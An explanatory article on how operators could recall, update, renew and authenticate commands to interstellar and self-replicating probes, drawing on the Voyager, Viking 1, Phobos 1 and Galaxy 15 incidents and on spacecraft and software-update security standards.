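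The probe also has to face home. Probes in the swarm design fly edge-on to limit damage from gas and dust, and turn their flat side forward to exchange signals with Earth. A probe flying edge-on will miss a command unless the sender repeats it or both keep to a timetable.

A beam sent to the probe continues past it towards the target, so a recall meant to avoid contact with the target's inhabitants could reveal the senders. According to *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018), a 100-gigawatt array pointed at the planet Proxima b would look about as bright there as Venus does from Earth, at least to eyes or instruments that can detect its colour. At 1 megawatt, the same array would be far too faint for a human eye to see, so home should use no more power than the command needs.

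### The Doppler shift

A probe that is moving away receives light at a lower frequency than home sent it. The frequency changes by the factor

√((1 − β) / (1 + β))

which is 0.82 at 0.2c and 0.07 at 0.99c. Laser light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre reaches the slower probe at 1.2 micrometres and the faster one at 14 micrometres, in the thermal infrared, where it needs a quite different detector. The same factor reduces both the energy of each photon and the number that arrive per second. At 0.2c the received power falls by a third, and at 0.99c it falls to half a percent of what a stationary probe would receive.

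If operators know the probe's speed, they can allow for the Doppler shift, but even a small error in that speed matters. With a filter 0.1 nanometres wide, an error of about 12 kilometres per second in the speed of a probe at 0.2c would move the signal to the filter's edge. The swarm design makes this harder because its probes leave at different speeds. If the launches take a year, the speeds of the first and last probes differ by up to about 3,000 kilometres per second, and the wavelengths they receive differ by about 1 percent, more than 100 times the width of the filter. Either operators send the command at many wavelengths or each probe tunes its own filter.

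Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison (2020), in *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication*, count pointing accuracy and Doppler shifts from uncertain probe speed among the greatest difficulties in sending data home from a swarm of low-mass probes. They find no fundamental physical limit that rules out the link, but current technology falls well short in several areas. Commands sent from home would face both difficulties.

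### Stop commands and software updates

A stop command can be very short because the probe already carries the instructions for stopping. The message only has to trigger them and show that it is genuine. This makes a stop command much more robust than an update, because operators can repeat it thousands of times, spread it over a wide beam, and send it slowly enough for a damaged receiver to pick up.

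Operators at home can shorten an update by sending only the changes, as software companies do with patches, but then they must know exactly what is in the probe's memory. That is easy for a probe with a fixed program. A probe that learns, or has rewritten parts of its own software, may no longer match the copy at home, and a patch made for the wrong version could break it. For such probes it may be safer to send the complete program, if the link can carry it.

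Over 100 light-years, one of Barlow's data-carrying "fast packets" travelling at 0.1c would deliver a complete update sooner than the 1-megawatt telescope from the table only if the update were larger than about 120 gigabytes. The packet would arrive 900 years after a signal that left with it, and the telescope could spend those years sending about 34 bits per second to a 1-metre mirror. With the kilometre-wide array, the threshold is 10,000 times higher.

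Colonies with factories could build even bigger mirrors, so fast packets would probably be useful only for enormous updates or for colonies that have not yet built a good receiver. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* also points out that allowing any updates makes the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

### Installing an update safely

A bad update can do more harm than the fault it was supposed to fix. If it breaks the receiver, home can't send another. Engineers on Earth reduce this risk by keeping the old version and making the return to it automatic. On a probe, the procedure could work like this:

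1. The probe stores the new version in separate memory and goes on running the old one.
2. It checks that the update is complete and has a valid signature.
3. It runs the new version on a spare computer, using data recorded earlier in the flight, while the old version stays in control.
4. It switches to the new version for a trial period. A separate timer, which the new version cannot change, restores the old version at the end of the trial unless the new one has passed a set of tests.
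5. If the new version passes, it takes over permanently. The old version stays in memory that no update can overwrite.

For a spacecraft near Earth, the last test of an update can be whether operators hear from the spacecraft and are satisfied with what they receive, after which they confirm the update. At Proxima, this exchange would take 8.5 years. If operators on Earth transmit a steady signal, the probe can run a quicker test, checking within hours that the new version still points the receiver at Earth and decodes the signal. Passing this test shows only that operators could still correct the update, not that the update is good.

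If the tests measure progress on the original mission, the probe will reject any correction that changes the mission. For example, if home orders a probe to survey only planets with signs of life, the new program will survey fewer planets and fail the test, and the timer will restore the program that surveys them all. The tests should check only whether the probe works and can still receive orders, not its goals.

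Restoring the old software also can't undo what a faulty update has already done, such as burning propellant. The trial version should therefore have no access to the main engine or anything else that could do permanent damage. A self-replicating probe should not build copies during a trial either, because the copies would leave with software that is still being tested.

With a swarm, operators at home can try an update on a few probes first. At 0.2c, an update sent four years after launch reaches the test probes in year 5. If the trial is short, their reports get home in year 6, and the update reaches the other probes in year 7.5. If the trial update is sent in year 10 instead, the other probes receive the update in year 18.75, about two and a half years before they pass Proxima. Testing on an identical probe kept at home is much faster, but that probe has not spent years flying through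 interstellar gas and may not have the same faults.

### The repair of Voyager 1

The most distant spacecraft repaired so far is Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977. On November 14, 2023, it stopped sending readable data. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024), controllers could tell that it was still receiving their commands and otherwise working normally. The fault was in one of its three computers, the one that packages data for transmission.

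The engineers sent a "poke" command to prompt a response from this computer. On March 3, 2024, part of the data stream looked different from the rest (NASA, 2024). It contained a readout of the computer's memory, and Universe Today reports that a single failed chip had corrupted about 3 percent of that memory.

Nobody could repair the chip, and no single free space elsewhere in the memory could hold all its code. The engineers divided the code into sections and stored them in different places. They adjusted the sections to work together and corrected every reference to the old locations. They started with the code that packages engineering data, which they sent on April 18. The signal took 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1, and the reply took just as long. On April 20 they checked the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months. They then moved the other sections, and by June Voyager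 1 had resumed normal science operations.

Engineers rewrote the software of Voyager 1's 46-year-old computer from 24 billion kilometres away, which is encouraging for interstellar probes. But the fault was fairly manageable because the receiver still worked and the broken code affected only the data sent to Earth. The engineers also had time to move the code one section at a time, checking the result before they moved the next.

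On October 18 and 19, 2026, NASA's antennas detected no signal from Voyager 1. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on automatically. The signal returned on October 20, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. Engineers did not yet know what had caused the silence, so the thruster swap may not be what ended it, but the spacecraft recovered in about the time that one message and its reply would have taken.

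Data from Voyager 1 stopped again on November 14, exactly three years after the first failure, though the carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys the data, still arrived. Four days later the spacecraft was one light-day from Earth, 25.9 billion kilometres away. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," said the project manager, Suzanne Dodd (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). NASA was still diagnosing the failure on November 27 (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

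Sending and installing a correction gets harder as a probe ages. Voyager 1 loses about 4 watts of power each year, and Foust writes that NASA is worried that a disintegrating fuel tank diaphragm could block the thrusters. Without thrusters, the spacecraft could not keep its antenna pointed at Earth. A probe that takes 40 years to reach its star would be almost as old on arrival as Voyager 1 is now.

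### Genuine commands that ended missions

Operators have also lost working spacecraft by sending them bad commands. The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988. At the end of August, controllers sent it a command sequence containing an error, by most accounts a single missing character. The error set off a routine left over from ground testing, which turned off the thrusters that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, its batteries ran down, and controllers never heard from it again.

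The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for more than six years when its operators sent it new charging software in November 1982 to extend the life of its ageing batteries. The update overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. The operators tried for months to reach the lander, without success.

Both missions were lost because a mistaken command also cut off the means of correcting it. The commands came from the rightful operators, so a check for forgeries would have let them through. Distance was not to blame either, since a signal takes at most about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Voyager 2 survived a similar mistake in 2023, when a wrong command pointed its antenna away from Earth for two weeks.

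A timer like the one described above might well have saved Viking 1. If no signal had arrived from Earth during the trial period, the timer would have restored the old antenna data. Phobos 1 needed a faster response, because its batteries would have run down during a long trial. To survive that kind of error, a probe needs a rule, overriding any command, that turns the thrusters back on and finds the Sun, or home, again whenever the probe loses power or orientation. An interstellar probe cannot use solar panels, but it still has to keep its receiver pointed toward home.

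### When every question takes years

Repairing Voyager 1 required at least two exchanges, one to read the memory and one to move the code. For a probe coasting at 0.2c, each exchange multiplies the time since launch by 1.5. If a fault occurs five years after launch, the command to read the memory arrives in year 7.5 and the repair in year 11.25. Both can reach the probe before it passes Proxima only if the fault occurs in the first 9.4 years of the flight. The limit is 14 years for a fault that needs only one command and 6.3 years for one that needs three exchanges.

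Home therefore can't diagnose an interstellar probe by trial and error, as the Voyager team can, and has to get as much as possible out of each exchange. The probe could send a full readout of its memory as soon as it detects a fault, so that home's first reply can be the repair. At 266 bits per second, a megabyte would take about eight hours, which is short compared with the delay. A gigabyte would take almost a year, so probes with large memories would have to send a summary and the parts most likely to matter.

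Home could also send several repairs at once and instruct the probe to try each in turn, restoring the old version whenever a repair fails its test. Because the trial and error happens on the probe, each attempt takes hours instead of years. But the probe has to test the repairs itself, and if the fault is in its testing code, it may reject the repair that would have worked.

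## What a probe should do when it hears nothing

Repairs, updates and stop commands all depend on a message getting through. If a probe has received nothing for years, home may be gone, the probe's receiver may have failed, someone may be jamming the signal, or the people at home may have nothing to say. The builders have to decide before launch what the probe will do, because nobody can send it new instructions during the silence.

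The probe can help narrow down the cause of the silence by counting the photons its receiver collects from the Sun, which shines whether or not anyone on Earth is transmitting. If the count falls to zero, the receiver has failed or points the wrong way. A count far above normal suggests jamming. If the count is normal but the probe finds no message, the receiver probably works, and either Earth is not transmitting or its beam is missing the probe. The probe can't tell from sunlight whether anyone is left on Earth to transmit.

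### Continue or stop

Under a *fail-continue* default, a probe carries on with its mission until it receives an order to stop. Under a *fail-stop* default, it stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue.

| Cause of the silence | Fail-continue | Fail-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Home is gone | The mission goes on, and nobody can correct it | The mission ends |
| The receiver has failed | The mission goes on, but no recall can reach the probe | The probe stops, permanently if it can't fix the receiver |
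| Someone is jamming the signal | The mission goes on, and the jammer can block a recall | The jammer ends the mission |
| Home has nothing to say | The mission goes on, as home wants | The probe stops by mistake |

Home can prevent the mistake in the last row by sending regular *renewals*, short messages that tell the probe to continue. With the larger transmitters described earlier, each would take seconds at most to send. The probe also needs proof that a renewal is genuine and recent, or anyone with a recording of an old one could keep the probe going.

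Jamming is a serious weakness of the fail-stop default because an attacker can drown out the renewals with enough light or noise, without a secret key or a forged command. A receiving telescope sees a small patch of sky, so the jammer has to be almost in line with home or bright enough for stray light to swamp the detector. That is hard for a stranger but fairly easy for someone who controls a craft following the probe. Under the fail-continue default, jamming makes no difference until home wants to recall or correct the probe.

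For a flyby probe that only takes pictures, fail-continue seems clearly better, because stopping by mistake would waste the mission and continuing by mistake would usually do little harm. With self-replicating probes, a mistaken stop would end the rest of the exploration, but a mistaken continuation may produce copies that nobody can ever recall. Builders should choose fail-stop if they worry most about losing control, but would choose fail-continue if they want exploration to go on after its makers are gone.

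### Command-loss timers

Existing spacecraft have a rule for silence. Each command from Earth resets an onboard clock, called a *command-loss timer*, to a fixed value, "for example a week" according to NASA's *Onboard Systems*. If the clock reaches zero, the spacecraft starts a preset response. Engineers assume that by then something on board has broken, so the response is mostly a search for a working receiver.

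Paula Morgan, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes the response of the Saturn orbiter Cassini. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, gives "several days" as the usual timer setting. When Cassini's timer ran out, the spacecraft would do the following:

1. Enter safe mode, which switches off everything inessential, and point its main antenna at the Sun. From Saturn, the Earth is always close to the Sun in the sky.
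2. Wait 15 hours for a command.
3. Swap one piece of radio equipment after another for its spare, with a pause of five to seven hours after each group of changes so that controllers could try to get through.
4. Switch to the second main computer and start again.

The loop ended only when a command arrived. JPL's engineers design other automatic responses to switch off eventually, so that a false alarm can't keep a spacecraft busy forever, but Morgan notes that they exempt this one. Morgan writes that fault protection usually doesn't have to guard against sabotage, so we can learn little from these timers about how to handle jamming.

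According to *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, a JPL document last updated in 1997, each Voyager starts swapping receiver hardware if it receives no command for six weeks. Before the winter of 1995–96, the limit was four weeks. If four rounds of swapping bring no command, the spacecraft permanently disables the routine and relies on a stored program called the Backup Mission Load, which keeps the instruments observing and the transmitter sending data for as long as the spacecraft works. Engineers had also stored directions for pointing the antenna at Earth until 2017 on Voyager 2 and 2020 on Voyager 1. Under this fail-continue default, a Voyager that could no longer receive anything would have kept sending data for decades.

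Voyager 2's timer had already both raised a false alarm and saved the mission. The false alarm came in April 1978, when controllers let a week pass without sending a command. The timer ran out and switched the spacecraft to its second receiver, which turned out to be unable to follow changes in the signal's frequency. The spacecraft later switched back to the first receiver, which soon failed completely. A week later the timer ran out again and selected the faulty second receiver, which controllers could use once they learned to match its frequency precisely.

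### Voyager 2 in 2023

On July 21, 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, blamed an error in a command meant to update the pointing. She said in WVTF's *NASA loses contact with Voyager Two after a programming error on Earth* (2023) that at Voyager 2's distance, two degrees shifted the aim almost to the orbit of Jupiter. The spacecraft could not receive ordinary commands or get its data to Earth.

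The controllers had programmed Voyager 2 to realign its antenna with Earth several times a year, and JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) gave the next date as October 15. If they did nothing, they could expect to regain contact then, 86 days after losing it.

Controllers tried to get through sooner. By August 1, several antennas working together had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but strong enough to confirm that the spacecraft was still operating. An antenna picks up a little of a signal that arrives off its axis, so a strong enough transmission can make up for poor pointing. The station at Canberra, Australia, sent what JPL called an interstellar "shout", ordering the spacecraft to turn its antenna back to Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on August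 4.

If Voyager 2's timer still had its 1990s setting, it would have run out around September 1, and the spacecraft would have begun testing receiver hardware that wasn't at fault. The October realignment was more useful because it addressed the actual problem and did not depend on the spacecraft detecting that anything was wrong. An interstellar probe should therefore also realign its receiver on a fixed schedule, not only after it loses power or orientation.

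### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15 is a television satellite in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. On April 5, 2010, it stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat, but its transmitters stayed on and its solar panels kept facing the Sun. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to move the satellite or switch off its communications equipment. Intelsat then tried to force a shutdown by overloading the power system with a stronger signal, but this also failed.

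Galaxy 15 drifted east past its neighbours, ready to rebroadcast any signal it picked up in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an open microphone. Operators rerouted signals to avoid interference during 15 close passes. SpaceNews reported in January 2011 that Intelsat had traced the fault to an electrostatic discharge that disrupted the onboard software, and had ruled out solar activity, although early reports had blamed a solar storm.

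A side effect of Galaxy 15's design finally stopped it. Without commands, the spinning wheels that held its orientation would reach their limit, the solar panels would turn away from the Sun, and the battery would run down. Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, writes that engineers expected this in August, but the satellite kept its orientation until mid-December. Its electronics reset on December 23, and it began accepting commands again. Satellite Today's *Intelsat Restores Power to Galaxy 15; Recovery Efforts Underway* (2010) says that the command unit was designed to reset after a complete loss of power. An interstellar probe with a nuclear power source might not lose power for decades.

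Intelsat and the manufacturer then gave Galaxy 15 a fail-stop rule. According to SpaceNews, a software patch would shut down the communications equipment after 21 days without specific commands from the ground. Intelsat lost control of the satellite on August 10, 2022, regained it on August 14 and lost it again the next day. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes Intelsat's notice to regulators that the equipment would switch off if no command arrived by August 31.

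The payload shut down on that date. Via Satellite (2022) attributes the shutdown to Intelsat's engineers, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributes it to the automatic rule, which seems more likely because Intelsat had already lost command. The satellite transmitted out of control for about three weeks this time, compared with more than eight months in 2010. But it kept drifting through other satellites' positions after the shutdown, and Intelsat still had to coordinate with their operators to avoid collisions. A fail-stop rule on a fast flyby probe has the same limitation, since switching the probe off does not slow it down.

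### Barlow's renewal rule

Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* applies a fail-stop rule to a whole galaxy of probes. The first probes go to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and set up "Level 1" colonies of machines, without people. These colonies launch the probes that set up Level 2, and so on outward. Every colony reports to its parent colony and takes updated instructions from it, so orders from Earth spread through a tree of colonies.

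In Barlow's scheme, the Level 1 colonies ask Earth every 100 years, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they mothball the project and send an order through the tree of colonies to build no more self-replicating probes. Barlow's concern is that humanity may die out or lose interest. The other simple option would be to carry on regardless, but Barlow chooses to halt "for simplicity".

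If half of Earth's answers get lost, each independently of the rest, the chance that ten in a row go missing is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But the exploration lasts about 10 million years, long enough for 100,000 questions. A colony would have its first run of ten missing answers after about 200,000 years on average, so it would almost certainly halt the project by mistake. Repeating answers takes little effort, and if Earth sent each one four times and the losses were still independent, the chance of losing ten answers in a row would fall to about 1 in a trillion.

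This calculation fails when the missing answers share a cause. If Earth loses its only transmitter, every answer goes missing, however many times Earth meant to send it. The Voyagers have this weakness. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) explains that only one dish, in Canberra, has enough power to send them commands. NASA scheduled upgrades that would keep the dish offline from May 2025 to February 2026, except for brief returns in August and December. If NASA had sent Voyager 2 the wrong pointing command of 2023 just before such a gap, the probe would have had to rely on its automatic realignment.

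Missing answers are much weaker evidence that home is gone if a single failure could explain them all. As a rough example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that home disappears and, if it survives, a 1 percent chance that it has no working transmitter for the whole 1,000 years. If each answer independently had a 50 percent chance of being lost and transmitters never failed, ten missing answers would make it 91 percent likely that home is gone. Including the possible transmitter failure lowers that to 48 percent, and asking ten more times would raise it only to about 50 percent. Waiting 1,000 years probably helps mainly by giving people at home time to build another transmitter.

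Halfway through the exploration, the wait adds only about 2 percent to the 46,000 years that a stop signal needs to reach the front.

The larger problem is that only the Level 1 colonies follow the fail-stop rule. A more distant colony that loses contact with its parent never receives the order to halt, and Barlow gives no rule for that case, so it would presumably keep building. Barlow does suggest built-in limits on the number of probes or generations, which would eventually stop a lost branch without any message.

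Home could instead require every colony to have a recent yes, passed down the tree, but this is hard over long distances. At 45,000 light-years, a yes passes through about 450 links. If each link carried 99 percent of messages, only about 1 percent would get through all of them, so each colony would have to store the latest yes and repeat it until the next colony confirmed receipt. Even then, the yes would be at least 45,000 years old when it reached the front, and home might have changed its mind or disappeared in the meantime.

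### How long to wait

If a probe has to request each renewal, its timer must run longer than the request and reply take to travel. This round trip takes about 8.5 years at Proxima, 40 years for Barlow's most distant Level 1 colonies and 200 years for a colony 100 light-years from its parent. Barlow's 1,000-year limit allows 25 successive exchanges at 20 light-years, but only five at 100 light-years.

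Home can avoid the round trip by sending renewals unprompted on a fixed schedule. The timer must then outlast any gap in transmission that home might leave while still wanting the mission to continue. For a coasting probe, the gap grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − β), just as a delay in sending a command does.

Suppose people at home send a renewal every year but might need five years to replace a destroyed transmitter. They could then send two renewals as much as six years apart, which would reach a probe receding at 0.2c as much as 7.5 years apart, by clocks at home. A probe with a shorter timer might stop because of a fault that they were about to repair.

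But a timer that long gives limited protection on a short flight. A probe at 0.2c reaches Proxima in 21 years, so a 7.5-year timer runs out before arrival only if the last renewal leaves home within about 11 years of launch. At 0.99c, the six-year gap stretches to 600 years, while a trip of 100 light-years takes only 101. A timer set to tolerate that gap could never run out during the flight, so a fail-stop rule could only take effect after arrival.

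If a probe at Proxima searched for a working receiver by changing one component and then waiting for controllers to find out and respond, as Cassini's design allowed, each attempt would take a full round trip. With a steady signal from home, like the one suggested for testing updates, the probe can try every combination of components in a few days. It can check its mirror and detector even faster using sunlight, but not the equipment that decodes messages.

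### Waiting without irreversible steps

A third option lies between these two defaults. A probe that stops receiving renewals could keep its power and receiver on, continue to observe and report, and put off anything it can't undo. For a self-replicating probe, this mainly means not launching copies.

Barlow proposes something similar for planets with complex life. The probe could report its discovery, build a factory, explore the system and then wait for instructions from Earth, or it could report and do nothing until instructions arrive. The second option is safer because the factory is a large change to the system. If a probe found extraterrestrial intelligence or traces of it, Barlow's simplest option is again to report and do nothing until instructed.

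Voyager's Backup Mission Load is also somewhat cautious. It continues the observations but cancels calibration manoeuvres that might need corrections from Earth. When engineers switched Voyager 1 to orientation equipment untested since 1980, they first made a temporary change that reversed itself automatically. JPL's *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance* reports that they made the final change nine days later, after evaluating the backup equipment.

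Any irreversible action that a probe does take needs its own time limit. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft whose new software lacked the fix for a faulty countdown timer. Its builders had planned an independent timer to cut off the thrusters but lacked the resources to install it. The thrusters kept firing after they should have stopped, and the mission ended.

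Under this waiting rule, a jammer can delay copying but can't make the probe abandon its mission, because the probe resumes work when a genuine renewal gets through. If home is gone, however, the probe waits until it breaks down. That outcome suits builders who feared uncontrolled copying, but not those who wanted exploration to continue without them. Builders could let the probe make spare parts to survive a long silence while still forbidding it to launch anything.

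Some steps can't wait, such as braking at the target. The probe must either burn its propellant or coast past, and it can't undo either choice. JPL's engineers face a milder version of this problem. During critical events, Morgan writes, they put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, because there may be no second chance. Builders of an interstellar probe would have to settle each such case before launch. Unless the probe's arrival might harm someone, braking is usually the better choice, because a probe in orbit can still receive and follow orders.

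The rule also depends on the probe recognising which steps are irreversible. A fixed list could cover engine burns and launches, but it would miss dangers nobody foresaw, such as a mining operation that contaminates a living planet. A more capable program could assess unfamiliar cases, but if its goal is to complete the mission, it might class too many steps as harmless. That is a reason to have a separate onboard system make the decision.

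## How a probe can tell a genuine command from a forgery

Renewals, updates and stop commands are safe only if nobody but the people at home can send them. Anyone with a strong enough laser can shine light on the probe's mirror, and a transmitter in line with the Sun looks to the probe as if it is at home. The probe therefore has to use a message's contents to *authenticate* it, which means checking that it comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it on the way.

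### How a spacecraft checks a command today

Sank (2026), in *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication*, describes the procedure at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. It relies on a secret key that the control centre and the spacecraft both hold:

1. The control centre gives the command a number higher than that of any earlier command.
2. It encrypts the command with the secret key, using a standard cipher called AES.
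3. It uses the key to calculate a 128-bit *authentication code* from the encrypted command, its number and its length, and attaches the code.
4. It adds error-correcting bits and transmits the result.
5. The spacecraft corrects any transmission errors and checks that the number is higher than the last one it accepted.
6. It calculates the authentication code with its own copy of the key. If the two codes match, it decrypts the command, passes it on and stores the new number. If they differ, it deletes the command and leaves the stored number alone.

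A forger without the key can do little better than guess the code, and each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of succeeding. Encryption alone would not stop a forger, because decryption produces some output from any string of bits. The spacecraft corrects transmission errors before it checks the code, so a command that passes error correction but fails the check suggests an attack. Sank warns that error correction occasionally misses an error, so a failed check does not prove there was an attack.

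The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats, has a similar method. On the internet, two computers usually negotiate keys and settings before they exchange data. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains that spacecraft skip this step, partly because contacts are short and signals take a long time to arrive. Instead, engineers choose the algorithms before the mission begins, and the spacecraft follows the control centre's instructions. This suits an interstellar probe, since a negotiation of four messages with a probe at Proxima would take 17 years.

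NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) requires missions to encrypt their commands. It cites past incidents with civil spacecraft, and end-of-mission experiments that found spacecraft without encryption or authentication particularly vulnerable. But deep-space missions, which NASA defines as those more than 2 million kilometres from Earth, may limit these protections if the burden is significant and the threat is low. That is reasonable for a probe at Saturn, because few people have the equipment to reach it.

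The exemption would suit an interstellar probe badly, even though the probe would be deeper in space than any other spacecraft. Its builders can't know who will have powerful transmitters in fifty years, let alone in 10,000. Authenticating commands would also be a small burden. Goddard's format adds 26 bytes for the length, number and authentication code, which would take three and a half minutes to send even at one bit per second.

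### Shared keys and public keys

With a shared key, anyone who can check a command can also forge one. If every probe in a swarm carried the same key, someone who captured one probe could command them all. Home could give each probe its own key, but probes that also need to check one another's messages would need a key for every pair, or 499,500 keys for a thousand probes. CCSDS says that separate keys may become impractical as the number of pairs grows, and suggests that larger constellations consider other approaches.

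Replication makes shared keys riskier, because a copy built at another star has to get its key from its parent. If the parent passes on its own key, capturing one copy exposes every probe that uses it. If the parent generates a new key, it has to send that key home. It could encrypt the message with its own key, but anyone who recorded the message and later captured the parent could read it.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because a captor can't sign commands with the public key that each probe passes on to its copies. A captor could still replace the public key inside a captured probe and have it build copies that obey the captor, but the other probes would keep rejecting the captor's commands.

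Signatures also work better through relays. In Barlow's tree of colonies, each colony could forward home's order with the original signature, and the next could check it without trusting its parent. A colony that had gone wrong could delay or withhold an order but could not rewrite it. With a separate shared key for each link, every colony would check the order and then authenticate it again for the next link, so one bad colony could rewrite the orders for all its descendants.

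Engineers already protect messages in this way on networks with long delays. In the Bundle Protocol, designed for intermittent links, each relay stores a message until it can pass it on. Bundle Protocol Security, an internet standard since 2022, protects the message itself instead of each link, so a relay can forward a message without holding the key needed to alter it. Its default methods use shared keys, but it also allows signatures. It doesn't specify how the keys reach the nodes, which is the hard part for a self-replicating probe.

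### Old commands sent again

A valid signature shows who signed a command but not whether it is still current. In a *replay attack*, someone sends an old, genuine command again at a time when it does harm. An order to shut off the engine, recorded after a test during the cruise, would be disastrous if the probe received it again while braking at its target.

The rising command number prevents this, as long as the numbers don't run out. Sank calculates that ten years of nonstop commands at a million bits per second would use about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, which fit in 40 bits. The standard allows 64 bits, enough for about 300 million years at the same rate.

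The probe is more likely to lose count. Under the Goddard standard, a cold reset returns the spacecraft's stored count to zero. The control centre still has the true count and can continue from it, but the spacecraft would apparently also accept a recording of any earlier command sent under the same key. An interstellar probe should keep its count in several memories that survive a loss of power. A self-replicating probe must also give its count to each copy it builds, or the copy might obey commands that the control centre withdrew centuries ago.

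An attacker can also push the count too high. In a *fast-forward attack*, someone who briefly gains control of a key sends a command with an enormous number, and the probe then rejects every genuine command as old. Sank suggests limiting how far the number may jump. If the limit is too tight, though, a probe that has missed many commands will reject the next one it receives.

The Goddard standard also allows numbers based on the date, calculated by multiplying the seconds since a fixed moment by 128. Different control centres can then issue commands without sharing a count. This would be useful over centuries, when one institution may have to take over from another that left poor records.

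Commands can also arrive in the wrong order, especially through relays. A probe that has accepted command 42 will reject command 41 as a replay, even if 41 is the recall. CCSDS describes a version of this fault in today's systems, in which a spacecraft rejects commands resent by the ground and reports them as security failures. The Goddard standard lets missions with long delays accept some commands out of order. A simpler way to protect stop commands, which matter most, is to number them separately, so that accepting other commands never makes the probe reject a stop command as a replay.

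### Old software and missing news

The Update Framework's *Security* defines two related attacks on software updates. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker passes off an old version as a new one, usually because the old one has a known weakness. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending the computer what it already has, so that it never detects anything newer.

A probe can prevent most rollbacks by refusing any version older than the newest it has received. But suppose home sends version 5 to fix a dangerous fault in version 4, and an attacker blocks it. The probe never received version 5, so it will still accept version 4. A new copy is even more vulnerable if its only record is of the version its parent had at launch.

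A computer on Earth can ask a server for the latest version by sending a random number, which the server signs together with the current version. Nobody could have recorded the reply in advance, because nobody knew the number. A probe at Proxima can do the same, but the answer takes 8.5 years and is more than four years out of date when it arrives.

An expiry date lets the probe detect missing updates without having to query home. Home regularly sends a signed statement of the latest version that expires on a set date. If no newer statement arrives by then, something is wrong, but the probe can't determine whether someone is withholding the statements or home has stopped sending them. It then follows the rule its builders chose for this case.

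The expiry date has to allow for the journey. A statement that expired a year after signing would be useless to a colony 100 light-years away. If home sends a statement every year and sets each to expire two years after its expected arrival, the colony will notice a freeze within two years, although its latest news from home will still be a century old.

To use expiry dates, the probe must know the time. A clock on a probe travelling at 0.2c runs 2 percent slow and is five months behind when it reaches Proxima, but a probe that knows its speed can correct for this. A clock that stops is a bigger problem. If the probe restarts and sets its clock from an external signal, an attacker can replay an old time signal to make expired orders valid again.

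The probe should therefore never accept a date earlier than that of the newest signed statement in its memory. It can also check the date using astronomical measurements. The Sun's brightness falls with the square of the distance, so a coasting probe that measures this brightness to within 1 percent can calculate how long it has been travelling to within half a percent, or 18 days after ten years. After stopping at a star, it could time pulsars, which are remnants of dead stars whose spin slows at known rates.

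People who secure software on Earth disagree about whether regular statements are worth the trouble. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls them "by far the most controversial part" of The Update Framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat is central for a probe, since an attacker would want to withhold a recall.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework is an open design for delivering software safely even when attackers have stolen some of the signing keys. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software. The framework divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys. Several of the signed files contain *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

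| Role | What its keys sign | Possible use on a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the probe should trust for every role | Replacing keys |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Approving updates |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all the lists of approved files | Preventing a mixture of old and new parts |
| Timestamp | A short, frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Showing that the news is recent |

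The snapshot role prevents a *mix-and-match attack*, in which an attacker combines genuine files that were never meant to run together. Without it, a probe might run an old navigation program with a new engine program that uses different units.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp has a separate key. A computer has to sign the timestamp automatically at short intervals, so the timestamp key stays online, where thieves are most likely to reach it. The other important keys can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can hide new software for a while but can't approve any, and the framework's designers consider the risk minimal.

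The risk is greater for a probe that stops unless it receives renewals. If the timestamp also served as the renewal, someone who stole the timestamp key could keep the probe going after home had decided to let its permission lapse. Renewals should therefore be signed with a separate key, which home could keep offline because a person can easily sign one message a year.

Each role can also require several keys to sign together, so that stealing one is not enough. The root role is where this matters most, because the root keys can replace all the others. A probe that trusts version N of the root list would replace it as follows:

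1. It looks for version N + 1.
2. It checks that enough of the keys named in version N have signed the new list.
3. It checks that enough of the keys named in the new list have signed it too.
4. It checks that the version number has gone up by exactly one, and stores the new list.
5. It repeats these steps until it finds no newer list.
6. Only then does it check whether the latest list has expired.

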